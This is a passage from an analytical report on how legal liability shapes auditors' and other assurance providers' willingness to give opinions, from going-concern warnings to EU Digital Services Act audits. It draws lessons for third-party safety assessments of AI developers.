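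The warning is a convenient measure of caution because the auditor has to use judgement, readers can see the decision, and later events show which companies failed. If auditors warn fewer equally weak companies after lawsuits become less likely, fear of lawsuits probably explains some of the earlier warnings. Those earlier warnings were not necessarily all useful, since some went to companies that survived.

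### Fewer warnings after the 1995 Reform Act

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 reduced auditors' exposure to fraud claims by investors. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, examined the last audit report before bankruptcy for 383 public companies that failed between 1991 and 1998. After the Act, auditors were less likely to have warned that the company might fail. The comparison controlled for company size, financial stress, debt default, and delays in finishing the audit and filing for bankruptcy.

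The decline came among companies under little financial stress, where auditors had more room for judgement. This may matter for AI safety, where assessors must use judgement about nearly everything. The Act had also written into law the auditor's duty to evaluate whether a client would survive, and one might have expected that to produce more warnings.

A sample of bankrupt companies can show whether auditors missed more failures, but not whether they also raised fewer false alarms. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) therefore examines 1,871 financially stressed companies, whatever happened to them later. Auditors were less likely to issue warnings in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely again in 1999–2000. The second decline is difficult to attribute to the Act, which was already in force in 1996–97, although auditors may have needed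 a few years to see how courts would apply it. Weak companies could also raise money much more easily during the late-1990s boom, which their accounts might not fully reflect.

Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2006), in *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments*, extended the bankruptcy sample to 694 companies that failed between 1991 and 2001. They again found fewer warnings after the Act, and the decline was particularly large at the six biggest audit firms. This fits the economic models, in which a change in liability matters more to a firm with money to lose. It also fits the simpler explanation that investors mostly sued the biggest firms, so the Act gave those firms the most relief.

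Francis and Krishnan (2002) studied how auditors managed risk before and after the Act, and found that auditors were more likely to issue a going-concern warning when the threat of lawsuits was greater.

All these studies compare one period with another, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. For example, Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama found in a 2005 study that after Enron collapsed in late 2001, auditors became more likely to warn companies before they went bankrupt, although the 1995 Act was still in force. Public criticism and the prospect of tougher regulation seem to have made auditors more cautious without any change in investors' right to sue.

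### Differences between US states

The negligence rules that state courts developed in cases such as *Ultramares* and *Bily* allow a better comparison. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, classified states by who could sue an auditor for negligence and by how courts divided damages among defendants. Auditors were more likely to issue going-concern warnings to distressed clients from states where they faced more liability.

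States also differ in their industries and companies, so the researchers looked at two sudden changes in the law. In California, the *Bily* decision sharply restricted negligence claims by outsiders in 1992, and New Jersey's legislature did much the same in 1995. Auditors became significantly less likely to issue warnings to clients in those two states, relative to similar clients elsewhere. A national boom would have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference.

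This is probably the most convincing evidence that liability affects what auditors write. Its main weakness is that it rests on two events, and California and New Jersey could have differed from other states in ways unrelated to the law. California, for example, had an unusually deep recession in the early 1990s. The study also covers only companies that had an auditor, so it can't test the *Bily* majority's prediction that wide liability would leave young industries without audits.

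Gaver, Paterson and Pacini, in *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, studied accounts instead of audit reports, using 3,107 observations of the reserves that private property insurers set aside for claims between 1993 and 2004. Insurers must estimate these reserves, so an auditor can push them to set aside more. The results supported the idea that auditors insist on more conservative estimates in states where outsiders can sue auditors more easily. But state insurance regulators also influence reserves, and a state that is strict about auditors might be strict about insurers too.

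For an AI developer, the equivalent of larger reserves might be rerunning an evaluation or delaying a release because the assurance provider would not otherwise sign. Outsiders reading a clean opinion would not know about the dispute that preceded it.

### Protecting partners' own assets

In a traditional partnership, a partner can lose a house or savings because of a colleague's bad audit. A limited liability partnership (LLP) generally protects partners from this, although the firm can still lose its own assets. Large British audit firms became LLPs at different times after 2001, which allowed Lennox and Li (2012) to compare the same firms before and after the change. They found little sign that audits got worse.

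Firth, Mo and Wong (2012) got a different result in China, where some audit firms were partnerships with unlimited liability and others were limited companies. The partnerships were more likely to issue modified opinions, which depart from the standard clean wording.

Both comparisons are imperfect because firms were not assigned a legal form at random. Cautious auditors may prefer to work in partnerships, and British firms chose when to convert. English law had also protected auditors from claims by most outside investors since *Caparo*, so British partners may have had little to fear even before their firms converted. If so, the British result is weak evidence of what would happen if a legislature protected AI auditors who faced much larger claims.

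### Whether a warning protects the auditor

Auditors have a good reason to issue more warnings if warnings reduce their risk of being sued. This effect is hard to measure because auditors tend to issue warnings about the clients most likely to fail, and investors tend to sue when companies fail. Simply comparing lawsuit rates with and without warnings could therefore make warnings appear to cause lawsuits.

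Kaplan and Williams (2013), in *Do going concern audit reports protect auditors from litigation?*, estimated both effects together and found that a higher risk of litigation made auditors more likely to issue a going concern warning, and that issuing one made investors less likely to sue them. According to W. P. Carey Magazine's *Breaking bad news may deter suits* (2013), they narrowed 1,211 listed companies involved in securities class actions between 1986 and 2009 to 147 financially stressed companies with major auditors. Auditors had issued warnings in about a third of the cases.

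For 127 of the companies, the researchers also learned how the lawsuit ended. Auditors that had issued a warning were less likely to pay a settlement of more than $2 million. It was less clear whether a warning helped to get a case dismissed or to keep a settlement small. Kaplan suggested that some small settlements were payments to end weak lawsuits that would have cost more to fight.

The sample is small, and the method depends on assumptions about which factors influence lawsuits but not warnings, or the reverse. Still, the result makes sense, because investors who bought shares after a clear warning can hardly claim they were not told. A provider that found a gap in the testing of model X might similarly protect itself by describing the gap in its report. A general statement that AI is unpredictable would probably protect the provider much less, because readers would not learn from it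 about the problem that later caused their loss.

### More work or a higher price

The evidence on extra work is less direct because outsiders rarely see how many hours an audit took. They can see fees, but a higher fee might pay for more work or only compensate the auditor for the risk. Seetharaman, Gul and Lynn (2002) found that British auditors charged more when a client listed its shares in the United States, where investors can sue more easily. Listings in other foreign markets did not raise fees in the same way. But a US listing also requires extra reporting, so some of the increase would pay for work the auditor had to do regardless of liability.

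Public offerings allow another comparison, because expert liability under Section 11 is stricter than the rules for ordinary annual reports. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008) found that auditors charged more for initial public offerings than for later audits of the same companies, and that the accounts in the offerings were more conservative. The study covered only offerings that auditors had agreed to sign, so it missed any that were abandoned because no auditor would consent. The higher fees may also partly reflect the extra work that a company's first public accounts usually take.

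If expert liability mainly raises the price of an opinion, a developer planning a large offering could probably afford one. But financial auditors already knew how to audit a company's accounts, and a specialist testing group without a large firm's capital might not be able to offer the same service at a higher price.

### Refusing or leaving risky clients

In 1992 the six largest US accounting firms published a joint statement on what they called a liability crisis. They said they had spent $477 million on lawsuits in 1991, or 9% of their US auditing and accounting revenue, and were avoiding risky clients and even whole industries. Their claims need independent support because they were also campaigning for legal reform.

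Krishnan and Krishnan (1997) found that companies whose auditors had resigned carried a higher risk of litigation than companies that had dismissed their auditors. Shu (2000) also found that auditors were more likely to resign when a client's legal risk increased, and when the client no longer fit the kind of business the auditor preferred.

Resignations are clearer evidence of refusal than audit firms' statements, but the motive is still uncertain. The clients most likely to attract lawsuits also tend to have poor records, dishonest managers or trouble paying their bills. An auditor might resign because it can't get reliable evidence, and would have done so even if nobody could sue it.

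The Supreme Court's ruling in *Stoneridge v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008) allowed researchers to separate the effect of lawsuits from some of these other concerns. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Has Decreased Litigation Risk Changed U.S. Audit Firm Behavior?* explains that a failed audit usually damages an auditor's reputation as well as bringing lawsuits, so researchers struggle to tell which the auditor is responding to. The ruling reduced the risk of lawsuits without harming any auditor's reputation, because it made it harder for investors to sue outsiders, such as auditors, who had helped a company deceive them.

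After *Stoneridge*, auditors accepted more high-risk clients, charged them lower fees and issued fewer going-concern warnings. Shares in clients of the four largest audit firms fell when the Court ruled, particularly shares in companies with little cash or a high risk of litigation. Investors seem to have valued the chance to recover money from the auditor, as Dye's model of audit fees predicts. The timing seriously weakens this evidence, because the financial crisis began to affect almost every company's finances and audit fees in the same year.

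US law requires public companies to have an annual audit, which limits how far these findings apply to AI. If an auditor resigns, the company has to find another, often a smaller firm. The studies can therefore show risky clients moving between auditors, but not how many would have gone without an audit if the law had allowed it. A frontier AI developer that can't find anyone to sign a voluntary safety opinion can go without one.

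The law also requires reasonable assurance on the annual accounts, so an auditor worried about liability can't offer limited assurance instead. The studies therefore can't show how often liability would make an assurance provider choose the weaker opinion, which is one of the main choices facing AI assessors. Financial auditors also have detailed standards they can use in court to show they did their job. An AI assessor with the same liability but no settled standards might worry more about how a court would judge its work.

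### What auditors have paid

By 1993 the six largest US audit firms were spending $1.1 billion to defend and settle lawsuits, or 11.9% of their US revenue from auditing and accounting. A later estimate by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors of public companies, put the cost at about 15%. In 2008 a US Treasury advisory committee considered whether auditing could survive the threat of very large claims. The largest firms had told the committee that they faced 27 pending lawsuits seeking more than $1 billion each, including seven seeking more than $10 billion each.

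Claims of that size are a poor guide to what auditors pay. *The Changing Landscape of Auditors’ Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) identified $3.57 billion in payments by auditors, using court records for federal class actions that shareholders filed between 1996 and June 2016. The ten largest settlements made up 43% of this, and the largest was the $335 million that Ernst & Young paid over Cendant. Among auditors that paid something, the median payment was $3.5 million.

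| Year investors sued | Auditors sued | Share of resolved cases in which the auditor paid | Identified payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–98 | 73 | 77% | $760 million |
| 1999–2001 | 97 | 70% | $876 million |
| 2002–04 | 137 | 60% | $1,375 million |
| 2005–07 | 67 | 54% | $260 million |
| 2008–10 | 86 | 35% | $275 million |
| 2011–13 | 67 | 38% | $21 million |
| 2014–June 2016 | 13 | 33% | $1 million |

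The last two rows may understate the final cost, because 11 cases were still pending and long cases tend to end badly for auditors. The data also lack the auditor's payment in 77 cases. But these gaps are too small to explain the decline, and other work supports part of it. *Auditors and the post-2002 litigation environment* (Fuerman, 2012) analysed 1,169 lawsuits filed between 2001 and 2008 and found that auditors paid less in those filed after 2002.

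Better audits could have reduced the number of lawsuits, so Honigsberg and colleagues looked at lawsuits after companies made corrections to their accounts that reduced net income by at least 10%. Among 793 such corrections from 2002 onwards, investors sued the company's managers within a year about 10% of the time and the auditor about 2% of the time. After allowing for differences between the companies, the chance of a lawsuit against the auditor was roughly two percentage points lower from 2012 onwards. Inspections by the US audit regulator also showed no clear improvement in audits, with inspectors finding that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 31% of the audits they checked in 2005 and 29% in 2015, although they did not choose the audits at random.

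Part of the explanation is *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 only the person with "ultimate authority" over a false statement. Courts in some regions had previously let investors sue auditors that played a large part in preparing a client's statements. Honigsberg and colleagues compared those regions with others, using only lawsuits filed before the ruling so that changes in the kinds of cases investors brought would not affect the results. In the affected regions, courts dismissed more claims and auditors paid less. The test used fewer than 60 lawsuits, but the results were consistent across several measures.

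In California, one of the affected regions, an AI assessor that helps a developer draft its own safety report is now harder for investors to sue under Rule 10b-5 than one that signs a separate opinion. This strengthens the incentive, already present after *Central Bank of Denver*, to give private advice instead of a public opinion.

Auditors earned about $179 billion in US audit fees between 2002 and 2015. The settlements in the study totalled $1.9 billion over the same period, or roughly 1.1% of fees, far below the firms' estimate of 15% of revenue. Legal fees and claims that the study left out, such as those in state courts, must each account for some of the difference. If legal fees make up a large part of the total, a cap on damages would leave much of the cost in place.

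Expert liability has also cost auditors less than its legal rules suggest. Auditors that settled cases in which investors relied only on Section 11 paid an average of $4.9 million, with a median of about $725,000. These figures come from only 20 payments, and investors often combine Section 11 with fraud claims in the most serious cases, where the average payment was much higher. A frontier developer's offering could also be many times larger than most of those in the sample.

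Auditors face regulators and criminal prosecutors as well as private lawsuits. The US audit regulator issued 4 disciplinary orders in 2005 and 44 in 2015.

### Laventhol & Horwath and Arthur Andersen

Laventhol & Horwath was the seventh-largest US audit firm when costly civil lawsuits drove it into bankruptcy in 1990. It was a traditional partnership, so creditors could pursue the partners' personal assets, and current and former partners eventually agreed to pay about $48 million. Its failure helped persuade other firms to become limited liability partnerships.

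Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, is a more famous case but a worse example. Prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002 with obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. Many clients left that spring. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it gave up auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing of the business was left.

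No court had ordered Andersen to pay damages that it could not afford. It paid $110 million over Sunbeam and, with its international parent body, $112.5 million over Enron. Its worldwide revenue had been about $9 billion a year. The Enron figure understates what investors might have won from a healthy firm, because most of it came after Andersen had stopped auditing. The threat of Enron claims also made it harder for Andersen to find a merger partner. But a cap on civil damages would not have stopped clients from leaving after the criminal charge, or protected the firm's right to audit public companies, which the conviction threatened.

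## Episodes in which assurance providers refused, limited or gave an opinion

Financial auditors rarely face a new subject and a new liability at the same time, so their record does not settle how a provider responds when asked for an opinion on something unfamiliar, or when a legislature suddenly lets third parties sue over an opinion the provider has given for years. Regulators in the United States and the European Union have created both situations. Providers refused, offered a weaker report or signed a strong opinion, within days in some cases and after years of preparation in others.

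### Credit rating agencies in July 2010

A credit rating is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. From 1982 an SEC rule, 436(g), let companies quote the ratings of recognised agencies in a registration statement without the agencies' consent, so investors could not sue the agencies as experts under Section 11. After many highly rated mortgage securities failed in the financial crisis, the SEC (2009) asked the public whether to end the exemption. Congress ended it in the Dodd-Frank Act, effective 22 July 2010.

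Fitch announced its response three days earlier. It would not accept the new liability "without a complete understanding of the ramifications" and a way to reduce the risk, according to *U.S. reform exposes rating agencies to new liabilities* (Langton, 2010). Fitch would keep publishing ratings but would not let issuers put them in a prospectus. Banking Day's *Public bonds no longer rated by agencies* reported that Moody's and Standard & Poor's told clients the same, effective immediately.

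This hardly mattered for ordinary corporate bonds, because SEC rules did not require a company to mention its rating. But for many asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans, the prospectus had to disclose the rating if the sale depended on one, and the issuer could not lawfully do so without consent. Ford Motor Credit reportedly pulled a sale of bonds backed by car loans that Wednesday, and another issuer pulled one too, according to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

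On the Thursday, SEC staff issued a no-action letter, stating that they would not recommend enforcement against issuers that left the required ratings out of these prospectuses over the next six months. *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (Cross, 2010) presented this as a transition period in which issuers and agencies could adapt to the new law. The letter allowed Ford to go ahead with its sale.

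The agencies still refused consent in November, and SEC staff extended the relief "pending further notice" in *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010). An industry spokesman told American Banker that the entire public securitisation market would otherwise have closed in January. The relief was still in place more than 11 years later, when ten organisations and individuals signed Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022).

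Liability is the best explanation for this refusal. The agencies kept rating the same kinds of bonds and withheld only their consent to be named as experts. If the problem had been vague criteria or thin evidence, they would probably have stopped publishing ratings too.

The evidence behind ratings may still have mattered indirectly. A rating is a forecast, and agencies relied heavily on issuers' information, which they did not verify as an auditor would. An agency could reasonably have doubted that it could prove due diligence in court, even if it thought its ratings were good enough to publish. The Supreme Court also did not decide *Omnicare*, which protects sincere opinions that turn out wrong, until five years later.

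I'm less sure that the agencies would have kept refusing if it had lost them business. Issuers needed ratings and there were few agencies, so when they all refused, the pressure fell on the SEC, which gave way on the day the law took effect. If it had held firm, the agencies might have consented a few months later for a higher fee, or issuers might have moved to private offerings, where Section 11 does not apply. A law that required a safety opinion in every AI developer's prospectus could lead to the same standoff, and the regulator would have to choose between blocking an offering and waiving the opinion.

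### Year 2000 readiness at broker-dealers

In the late 1990s many computer systems stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. In March 1998 the SEC proposed that broker-dealers above a certain size make specific claims about their preparations, and that an independent accountant attest to whether there was a reasonable basis for those claims. The SEC's *Reports To Be Made by Certain Brokers and Dealers* (1998), a request for further comment issued that July, listed what each firm would have had to state:

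- whether it had written plans for preparing and testing its systems
- whether its board had approved the plans and a board member was responsible for carrying them out
- whether the plans covered all its operations, including subsidiaries
- whether it had assigned or hired people to do the work
- whether it had tested the solutions, and whether the results indicated that it had corrected the problems.

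The AICPA replied that some of these claims could not be measured consistently, because nobody had established criteria for fixing Year 2000 problems. It said accountants would therefore do very different amounts of work and produce reports of little use. It also worried that uninformed readers would rely on the reports too much. Other commenters doubted that accountants had the expertise. The AICPA offered agreed-upon procedures instead and volunteered to help design them.

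In the final version of *Reports To Be Made by Certain Brokers and Dealers*, the SEC accepted this and adopted a rule that could be met with a standard list of checks written by the profession. In the sample report, the accountant gave no opinion and took no responsibility for whether the checks were sufficient. The accountant also gave no assurance that the firm "is or will be year 2000 ready", and stated that only the firm, the SEC and the firm's self-regulatory body should use the report.

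The SEC published the reports anyway, so that broker-dealers could see whether a trading partner had a plan. A broker-dealer that lost money and sued its trading partner's accountant would have had difficulty winning under the negligence tests in *Ultramares* and the Restatement, because of the restriction and the absence of any opinion.

The last claim on the list, "corrected the problems", did lack criteria. It is about as vague as "adequate testing" in a developer's release procedure. But two competent accountants should agree on whether a board approved a plan, and the AICPA itself objected to only some of the claims. Accountants could have given opinions on the precise claims alone, so a shortage of criteria does not fully explain why the profession proposed replacing attestation altogether.

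Fear of lawsuits could account for the rest, since "undue reliance" by readers also leads to claims against the accountant. Cost could also be a reason. Commenters thought agreed-upon procedures would be quicker and less disruptive, and the SEC had estimated an average of $25,000 in fees for each of about 2,450 firms. Some in the industry did not want even the weaker report. ICI's *Comment Letter*, from the trade association for investment funds, opposed attestation and doubted that agreed-upon procedures would be feasible or would do much for firms' preparations.

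The SEC proposed an attestation but settled for a weaker report in the same year, with a fixed deadline of 31 December 1999 approaching. It never tried keeping the attestation and limiting accountants' liability. AI regulators might face similar time pressure.

### Interim reviews and comfort letters

Accountants review the quarterly accounts of listed US companies rather than audit them, which gives limited assurance. In 1979 the SEC adopted Rule 436(c), under which a review report does not count as part of a registration statement prepared or certified by an expert. Investors therefore cannot sue the accountant over the report under Section 11, though the accountant can still face claims for fraud. The accountant only has to file a letter acknowledging that the company is using the report.

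The SEC wanted more companies to have reviews and was concerned that expert liability would discourage accountants from doing them. A review is also too narrow to count easily as the reasonable investigation that an expert has to prove, so an accountant that fully met the review standard might still have lost in court. Reviews later became routine, and in 2000 the SEC made them compulsory before a company files its quarterly report.

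Accountants limit their exposure from comfort letters by controlling who receives them. The banks that underwrite an offering are also liable under Section 11 and want evidence that they investigated, so the company's accountant writes them a private letter. The accountant states that the letter is for the underwriters' use in that offering. If the accountant has reviewed the latest quarterly accounts, it can say that nothing came to its attention to suggest the accounts need material changes. It can say something similar about later changes in items such as debt or sales, but only for less than 135 days after the last period it audited or reviewed. After that, it can only list the checks it made and what it found.

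One accounting firm working for one client in one offering can sign an audit opinion with expert liability, a review report without it, and a letter that only a few underwriting banks may use. The firm's wording gets weaker as its legal exposure falls, but it also does less work, and the 135-day limit looks more like a rule about stale evidence than one about lawsuits. The banks are the kind of known, specific reader that can sue for negligence even in New York, so the firm can still be liable for a private letter.

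The arrangement has lasted for more than 40 years, and it is fair to conclude that providers will give limited assurance in large numbers when the law keeps their liability in proportion to their work. It is harder to say what they would have done otherwise. The accounting profession issued its standard for interim reviews only months before the SEC granted the exemption, so accountants had little time in which they had to decide whether to give reviews without it.

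### Greenhouse gas emissions in the SEC's climate rule

The SEC copied the idea in its climate disclosure rule, adopted in March 2024. Large listed companies would have had to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy if the amounts were material. The largest companies would have needed limited assurance on these figures from their 2029 financial year and reasonable assurance from 2033. Somewhat smaller companies would have needed limited assurance from 2031, but never reasonable assurance.

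A new paragraph in Rule 436 exempted limited assurance reports on emissions, but not reasonable assurance reports, from expert liability. The conditions were much like those for interim reviews. Commenters had warned that expert liability would make it harder to find providers, many of which would have been engineering and certification firms with no experience of Section 11.

Nobody has signed a report under the rule. The SEC suspended it in April 2024 after companies and states sued, and stopped defending it in March 2025. That September a federal appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defence.

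The exemption is therefore evidence only of what a regulator expected providers to do. Finding suitable criteria was less of an obstacle than for Year 2000 work, because companies had used the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a common method for counting emissions, for two decades. Some providers already gave reasonable assurance on emissions voluntarily, outside registration statements.

Even if the rule had survived, it would have been a poor test of how liability affects providers' willingness to give opinions. In 2033 the largest companies' providers would have had to do more work, give a stronger opinion and accept expert liability, all in the same year. If some had then withdrawn, it would have been impossible to tell which change was responsible. A regulator could separate the effects by making the changes at different times, or by extending the exemption from expert liability to reasonable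 assurance for a few years at a randomly chosen half of the companies.

### Sustainability reports in the European Union

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required limited assurance on large companies' sustainability reports from the start. The European Commission was to study whether reasonable assurance was feasible for companies and auditors and, if so, adopt standards for it by October 2028.

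In February 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that step as part of a package to cut red tape, saying that companies should not have to worry about higher assurance costs in the future. The final law, adopted in early 2026, dropped it. The package also removed most companies from the requirement.

Liability played no visible part in this decision. The directive left claims against auditors largely to national law, and the 2026 changes did not lower anyone's liability in exchange for the weaker opinion. The reporting criteria may have played some part. The standards contained more than 1,000 possible data points, and each company had to judge which topics mattered for its finances and for its effects on the world. Two careful auditors could easily disagree about such a judgement. But the Commission also set out to simplify the standards, and it could have done so while keeping the step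 to reasonable assurance.

The buyers of these opinions did not want to pay for stronger ones, and politicians agreed with them. Weak assurance can therefore result from low demand, whatever providers are willing or able to sign. The same could easily be true of AI developers, which currently buy safety assessments voluntarily. A researcher who counted only the reports would see limited assurance everywhere and might wrongly blame lawsuits.

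### Internal control audits under Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, required auditors to give an opinion on whether a company's internal controls over financial reporting were effective. Most auditors had never given a client's shareholders such an opinion. Internal controls are procedures such as requiring a second person to approve a large payment. An AI developer's release gate, which is supposed to block a launch until the tests are finished, is a similar control.

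The first opinions covered financial years ending from November 2004, just over two years after the Act. They gave reasonable assurance, in positive terms, and auditors bore full liability for them. When a company sells shares under a registration statement that incorporates its annual report, the auditor must consent to the use of its opinions on both the controls and the accounts. Investors can then sue the auditor as an expert over either opinion.

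Auditors signed thousands of these opinions in the first year and found serious weaknesses at roughly one company in six. So expert liability did not stop them from giving strong opinions on a new subject, or from giving bad news to clients that could fire them.

Auditors had several advantages that an AI assessor lacks today. In 1992 COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations, published a framework that gave companies common criteria for internal control. Auditors of large US banks had used such criteria since the early 1990s. The new US audit regulator wrote a detailed standard for testing controls, which also defined a material weakness. A single material weakness requires an adverse opinion. The auditors already knew the companies, because the Act required the same firm to audit both the controls and the accounts.

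That last requirement gave auditors a strong reason to accept, because a firm that refused to give an opinion on a client's controls would also have lost the audit of its accounts. The rating agencies lost nothing by refusing in 2010, because their clients kept paying for ratings that appeared outside the prospectus. Both groups faced expert liability, so what each stood to lose by refusing probably explains much of the difference in their responses.

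Clients paid heavily for the new opinions. Financial Executives International, an association of corporate finance officers, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and put the average first-year cost of complying with section 404 at $4.36 million, of which about $1.3 million went to the auditor. The regulator replaced its standard with a less demanding one in 2007. In a 2009 SEC survey, the average annual cost had fallen from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies in 2010. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that audit fees typically rose by about 13% when a company lost its exemption.

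This fits the economic models in which fees rise to cover the auditor's costs, though most of the increase probably paid for testing and nobody knows how much paid for liability. The cost of the opinions also doesn't show how accurate they were, and some companies with clean opinions on their controls later had to correct their accounts.

An opinion on internal control covers a single date, usually the last day of the financial year. An auditor giving a comparable opinion on AI might say that the controls over model releases were effective on 31 December, which is a much narrower claim than that the developer followed its safety framework all year.

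### Digital Services Act audits of large platforms

The closest precedent for an opinion on a safety framework is probably the annual audit under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The Act imposes special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks of their service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to public health (Article 34), and take reasonable measures against those risks (Article 35). Under Article 37, an independent auditor must judge each year whether they complied with these duties and many narrower ones.

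The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023) calls for reasonable assurance. Everyone the Commission had consulted on the level of assurance favoured this, but after it published a draft, some auditing organisations objected that this level would be difficult for the first audits. They also said they could not easily set criteria themselves without benchmarks from the platforms or anyone else.

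Mazars (2023), an audit firm, proposed limited assurance for the first audits in 2024 and reasonable assurance from 2025, when platforms and auditors would have a common understanding of the criteria. It wanted the audits to follow ISAE 3000, which requires clear criteria for limited assurance as well as reasonable assurance, so the need for time to learn is a better argument for its proposal than a lack of clear criteria. Mazars may also have preferred to take less responsibility while the rules were unsettled, but its letter contains no evidence of that and does not mention lawsuits.

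CCIA Europe (2023), which represents technology companies, suggested leaving open-ended duties out of the early audits and starting with those that a platform either meets or doesn't. The Commission kept the open-ended duties and the higher level of assurance but changed the criteria, so that auditors would judge each platform against the internal benchmarks its management used. According to Deloitte, this change matched the recommendations of many audit firms and platforms. An auditor that disagreed with a benchmark could comment on it but not replace it with its own.

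Platforms published 19 signed audits in late 2024, about a year after the final rules, 17 of them by EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The firms got usable criteria but no reduction in liability, so criteria may have been what they needed most. This isn't certain, because the firms had already been preparing for the work and none had said publicly that it would refuse.

In these reports, much as in the example of model X, the company makes the claim and the auditor examines it. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) opens with a statement by management listing the duties it believes YouTube met, followed by the accountants' report. Google (2025) used the same arrangement for its app store.

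### Counting the conclusions

KPMG, which also signs Digital Services Act audits, counted the results of the first two rounds in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Under the Commission's rules, an auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any of those conclusions is negative.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
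|---|---|---|
| Services counted | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments, or none given | 3 | 3 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Platforms began publishing a third round of reports in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found the reports long and hard to understand, and built a searchable library of them.

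Auditors were willing to give negative conclusions, and most of these concerned precise duties, such as telling users promptly what had happened to a complaint. In 2025 they gave 43% of platforms a negative conclusion on the duty to notify people of decisions about content they had reported.

Platforms must keep the documents behind their systemic risk assessments, and in 2025 auditors gave 87% of them an unqualified positive conclusion on this duty. On the duty to reduce the risks, only 30% received a positive conclusion without comments. Another 43% received a positive conclusion with comments, 9% received a negative one, and auditors withheld a conclusion for 17%. The same firms audited the same platforms under the same liability rules, so differences in liability cannot easily explain the gap. Auditors can check whether a platform kept a document, but whether its measures against harm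 to public debate are "reasonable" is a matter of opinion. KPMG linked the many comments to how broad and subjective these duties are.

The comments were mostly mild. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had largely confined themselves to procedure. For example, auditors of at least three platforms recommended clearer policies on when to assess the risks of a new feature before launch. Platforms must do this if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. None of these auditors said that a particular feature should have been assessed, which would have required them to decide what "critical" meant.

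Auditors therefore gave reasonable assurance despite vague criteria, but on a narrower question, roughly whether the platform had a process and followed it. They might treat a safety framework with undefined key terms similarly, giving an opinion that sounds stronger than the work behind it.

### Conclusions withheld during an investigation

Auditors also withheld conclusions at the fashion retailer Zalando, citing insufficient evidence. At several other platforms, they declined to give a conclusion on a duty because the Commission was already investigating the platform over it. For this reason, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusions on their risk management in the first round of audits.

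The European Contact Group, an association that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised its members to withhold conclusions in many cases. Its stated reason was that the Commission might have important evidence that the auditor had not seen. Albert believes the firms' real concern was liability, because the Commission might later contradict a clear conclusion and leave them open to legal or professional challenge. He also cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the DSA allows auditors to withhold conclusions on this ground.

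The stated reason is weak by the standards of financial auditing. Auditors regularly sign the accounts of companies under investigation, and regulators often know things that auditors don't. An investigation doesn't change the evidence in the auditor's file, but it makes it much more likely that someone with legal powers will soon check the auditor's conclusion. I think Albert's inference is probably right, if "liability" includes damage to a firm's reputation and its relations with a regulator.

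Unlike the others, FTI Consulting, a consultancy outside the group, reached conclusions even on duties under investigation when it audited X (formerly Twitter) in the first round. It was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on risk management. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and use of data affected the risks, and that X had claimed to have a separate assessment of data risks but never produced it. FTI worked under the same law and had the same kind of evidence as the other auditors, so neither the law nor the kind of evidence can have forced them to withhold a conclusion.

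When a company is under investigation, a negative conclusion is safer for the auditor than a positive one. If the Commission agrees, the auditor looks careful, and nobody can claim that the conclusion led them to trust X and lose money. FTI's main risk was a dispute with X, which rejected the recommendations and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO followed the group's advice and withheld conclusions on the duties under investigation. A positive conclusion on a duty that the Commission was investigating would be better evidence of an auditor's willingness to take risks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, and an auditor that had just approved X's compliance with those duties would have had to defend its conclusion.

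Auditors also disagreed about how investigations should affect the overall opinion. According to KPMG, BDO's individual conclusions on X were all positive or positive with comments, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditor gave no overall opinion because of investigations. Readers who compared only the overall opinions would have thought X had done worse.

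The liability behind all these opinions is uncertain but probably modest. The DSA lets users claim compensation from platforms that break its rules. It creates no special claim against the platforms' auditors and has no equivalent of expert liability under Section 11, so national law determines whether the auditors are liable. Because the Act makes platforms publish the reports, an auditor cannot restrict who reads them, though it can state that it accepts responsibility only to the platform. The audits are therefore evidence that firms will give reasonable assurance on risk management when it is compulsory for the client and the firms' exposure is modest, but not evidence of what the same firms would do if every investor in an offering could sue them.

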